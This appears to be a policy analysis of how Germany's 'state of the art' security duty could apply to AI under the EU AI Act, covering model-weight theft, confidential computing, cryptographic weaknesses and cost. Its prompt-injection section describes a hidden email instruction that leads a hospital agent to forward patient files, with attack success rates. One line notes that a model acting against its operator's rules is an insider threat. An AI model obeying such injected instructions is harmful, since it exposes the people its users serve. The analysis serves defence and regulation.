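Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the act delayed the fines, as Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* shows. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, order recalls, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so the BSI cannot apply its own view of the state of the art to them under the AI Act.

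The Digital Omnibus left that timetable unchanged but postponed Article 15, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The EU legislature mainly cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. National market surveillance authorities received their powers under the act on 2 August 2026, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains, but in practice they can use them only once member states have set the authorities up.

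The missing standards matter because a harmonised standard, once listed in the EU's Official Journal, gives companies that follow it a presumption of conformity. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one on the cybersecurity of AI systems to support Article 15. The AI Act standards were not yet available in July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems will also be able to rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A system that fulfils that act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

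The standard for Article 15 concerns high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, so it would not settle what Article 55 requires. Until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, their providers can rely on the Code. But the Omnibus states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the Commission can still find a signatory's security inadequate.

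## Applying the state-of-the-art test to the security of AI models

A duty to follow the state of the art works only if experts can name measures that meet it. In AI security, German guidance mostly covers AI systems in general, while the most detailed work on protecting model weights comes from the United States. Lawyers and security researchers do not seem to have connected the two. The arguments about the four cases below (stolen weights, prompt injection, weakened cryptography and cost) are therefore inferences from the law and the security literature, except where a named source makes them.

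### Existing guidance and the five security levels

The 2025 edition of the TeleTrusT handbook includes safeguards against model poisoning and prompt injection, according to Clyde & Co. Model poisoning means tampering with a model or its training data. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. The handbook also refers to a top-ten list of AI weaknesses from OWASP, a nonprofit for software security. TeleTrusT also runs a group on secure AI, separate from the handbook's task force, as its *Jahresbericht 2025* (2025) shows.

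The BSI has published guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. It wrote them with foreign partner authorities and with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Haufe Akademie's *Cybersecurity authorities publish AI guidelines*. The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data-protection authorities, recommends measures for developing and operating AI systems in its *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (2025). These recommendations are based on data-protection law, which protects personal data and not a developer's weights as such.

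The main reference on protecting the weights themselves is *Securing AI Model Weights* by the US research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior or security staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers each is meant to stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop leading state-sponsored groups, which can run more than 100 operations at this level a year. Level 5 is meant to stop the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

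A later RAND report extends the levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. In March 2026 a cross-industry task force published a first draft standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The goal is for developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

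It is hard to establish which level developers have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, prefaced an estimate by saying that this is "not publicly stated anywhere". In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but did not name a level.

### Stolen weights and the market for defences

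TeleTrusT's method compares measures on the market, so it can only be applied if the market offers suitable ones. Confidential computing, which RAND includes in level 4, is a good test case. A server normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and an administrator can then read the data from memory. Confidential computing moves the work into a shielded area, often on the processor chip itself, and makes the key available only there. TeleTrusT already had a chapter on it in 2023, which describes a system that deletes the data if someone tries to break in, so that only several independent people acting together, such as an administrator and an auditor, could access the data.

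Confidential computing does well on the handbook's first dimension, recognition by experts. RAND found overwhelming agreement that it was the next strategic step in protecting weights. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked what the field should do, and confidential computing came fourth in importance.

Proof in practice, the second dimension, is weaker. In mid-2024 RAND considered the technology not ready for production. Chip makers now sell it for AI processors, but Thiergart and colleagues still see gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the host computer's main processor, and vendors do not claim to stop physical attacks. The German authorities say in the DSK's *Confidential Cloud Computing* that, for cloud services too, the technique does not have the promised effect if someone physically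 attacks the hardware.

The same product therefore deserves different ratings against different attackers. Confidential computing is probably state of the art against a dishonest cloud administrator. But the government's 2015 memorandum requires a measure's practical suitability to appear assured, and that of confidential computing does not appear assured against an intelligence service that can get someone into the data centre. The handbook gives each kind of technology a single rating, which cannot show this difference.

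Leading models take up terabytes, so a developer can slow down a thief by limiting how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Copying a two-terabyte model over a line that carries one megabyte per second takes about 23 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The measure's score for recognition would therefore depend heavily on whom TeleTrusT asked.

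An opponent of the duty could argue that comparison is impossible here because only a few companies need to protect weights against states, and they keep their defences secret. These companies would then set their own standard, and could keep it low by doing little. The level 5 draft partly supports this worry, since security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it.

Many of the relevant measures come from outside the AI industry. The draft builds on the US government's general catalogue of security controls and on its construction rules for rooms that hold classified information. Under German law, a measure can be state of the art even if the regulated industry has not yet adopted it, so experience from banks or defence ministries could count as evidence. The BSI could also review a standard that developers propose, as it does for other sectors.

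This answer works less well near the top of RAND's scale, because a state-of-the-art duty could make developers adopt the best defences available but could not create missing ones. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that level 5 was "currently not possible". Some of what level 5 requires may never be sold commercially. Thiergart and colleagues consider their rules for vetting staff the closest that private companies can come to government security clearances, and they leave open whether that is close enough.

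### Prompt injection

Even the best available measure against prompt injection may not be good enough to stop ordinary attackers. For example, a hospital might use an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to read incoming email and book appointments. An attacker could then email the agent a hidden instruction to forward patient files.

The security consultancy HiSolutions (2025) said that no effective countermeasures yet existed for securing language models. Published success rates are hard to compare because they depend on the model, the task and the number of attempts. *Sicherheit und Ethik*, an anonymous German guide, reports that in Anthropic's tests a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time against an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The figure is second-hand and applies to an agent without extra safeguards, so it is only a rough guide. If attempts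 were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed about 86 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one trick often resists similar ones, but repeated attempts still help the attacker.

Thiergart and colleagues call the reliable detection of such content an open research problem and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Their draft therefore isolates outside data until it has passed automated checks and human review. This may be practical for training data, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to answer email, because a person would have to review each incoming message first.

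If the hospital's only duty were that its measures "should comply with the state of the art", it could fulfil that duty while the agent remained unsafe. It would comply by running the best proven filter, even if that filter missed one attack in ten. However, §30 also requires measures to be effective, so the BSI could object to a filter that a patient attacker can defeat in an afternoon.

Besides using a better filter, the hospital could restrict what the agent can access. The memorandum's definition of the state of the art includes modes of operation, so it can cover how a company uses a system as well as what it buys. The German digital-industry association Bitkom (2025) sets out the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access rights it needs for its task. An agent that can see free appointments but not patient files cannot forward the files, whatever instructions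 an email contains. Least privilege is much older than AI agents, and a court could well decide that the state of the art here is to restrict the agent. However, restricting the agent makes it less useful, and many companies want agents precisely because they can work across many systems.

Germany's highest standard, the state of science and technology, would be stricter because it can forbid what engineers cannot yet make safe. It could forbid any AI agent that reads strangers' messages from also opening sensitive files until researchers find a reliable defence. Such a ban is easier to justify for the hospital's agent than for a waterworks, because hospital staff can read the email themselves. A legislature could apply the highest standard to a few dangerous combinations of access and leave everything else under the state of the art.

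The four classic protection goals (availability, integrity, authenticity and confidentiality) were not written for a model that acts against its operator's rules. Thiergart and colleagues treat this danger as a distinct insider threat and largely leave it to later versions of their draft.

### Cryptography with unnamed weaknesses

An open standard is supposed to update automatically as experts stop trusting old methods. An announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) on 5 December 2026 is a difficult test of this. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies informed the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect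 the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics.

Experts had much more information in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named both targets: HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. According to the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), outsiders can easily verify a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. The AES result is harder to check, because even a computer-checked proof helps only if it proves the right statement, but experts at least knew which method to re-examine. After the December announcement, an expert who had to rate an algorithm for the handbook would not know whether to lower its score.

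Suppose the US government told the BSI in confidence which algorithms were affected. The BSI publishes a catalogue of recommended algorithms, which the handbook refers to. Deleting a single entry would show attackers where to look. The BSI could avoid this by withdrawing a whole family of algorithms at once, or by setting one deadline for replacing them all. The US government has done something similar by urging a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in general. If a company challenged the BSI in court, the judges would have to review a decision whose reasons the BSI wanted to keep secret.

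Under TeleTrusT's definition, a method can stop being state of the art because a better one exists, even if nobody has publicly broken it. Experts can conclude that the NIST standards are now the safer choice without knowing which older algorithm is weak. The announcement is therefore a strong reason to revise the UNINET example, in which post-quantum cryptography was not yet state of the art. However, experts would have to rely on the word of two companies and a government. They should also recognise specific standards rather than everything sold as "post-quantum", since HAWK belonged to that category too.

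For a time, Anthropic and OpenAI will know more about what is safe than most of the people who would judge their compliance. Both have brought forward their switch to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. TeleTrusT accepts that a company's subjective situation matters in deciding whether it has committed an offence. A waterworks that still used a weak algorithm in 2028 might argue that it could not have known which algorithm was affected, but Anthropic and OpenAI could not make that argument.

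### Who bears the cost of a theft

A rule like the German proportionality clause for critical facilities, which counts harm to the public, could require AI developers to buy security that they would not buy out of self-interest. Suppose a measure costs €50 million and lowers the chance of a theft from 10 to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer €200 million in lost business, the measure saves the developer €10 million on average, which is less than it costs. If the thief would also cause €2 billion of harm to other people, the average saving to the developer and the public together is €110 million, which justifies the cost.

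Gekker and colleagues make a related argument, though not about German law, for public investment in security measures that "individual companies cannot justify commercially". Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from such spending. They disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The argument also does not depend on their impartiality, because companies generally spend too little on preventing harm to others. This suggests that the state should pay for part of the protection, which a duty on developers alone would not achieve.

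But the harm from a stolen model is much harder to assess than the harm from a power failure. A power failure is obvious, the operator can count the affected households, and most of the damage stops once the supply returns. A developer may not notice that someone has copied a model, because the service keeps running, and nobody can reliably get the copy back. Using the copy is also cheap. In 2024, RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million.

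The German clause refers to the failure or impairment of a facility, and a theft of weights causes neither. If a legislature copied the clause for AI developers, the law might protect a chatbot's availability better than the secrecy of its weights. Article 21 of NIS2 is a better template because it covers the effects of an incident, not only the failure of a facility.

Critics could still object that nobody can quantify the harm. An authority that expects a catastrophe could justify almost any expense, while a developer that expects little harm could refuse nearly all of them. The law could narrow this dispute by tying the required level of security to what a model can do in tests, so that a model able to help build weapons would need more protection than one that summarises documents. RAND similarly excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure, but it calls the assessment of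 large-scale risks a nascent field, so tests would reduce the disagreement but not end it.

Besides costing money, security measures can slow down work, and RAND's experts disagreed most about those that do. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Under the level 5 draft, developers would have to keep weights in networks cut off from the internet and use encrypted physical media for large transfers between sites. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make it infeasible to train a model across several data centres. A developer would probably argue that slower research is part of the effort to be weighed under the law, and the German wording does not clearly rule that out.

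Proportionality is even harder to judge because developers have to plan secure buildings and specialised chips years in advance. An authority that looked only at a company's current models might find such spending disproportionate, but by the time a model justified the expense, it would be too late to start building. The Code of Practice partly avoids this problem because signatories have to consider what their models will soon be able to do when they decide which attackers to defend against.
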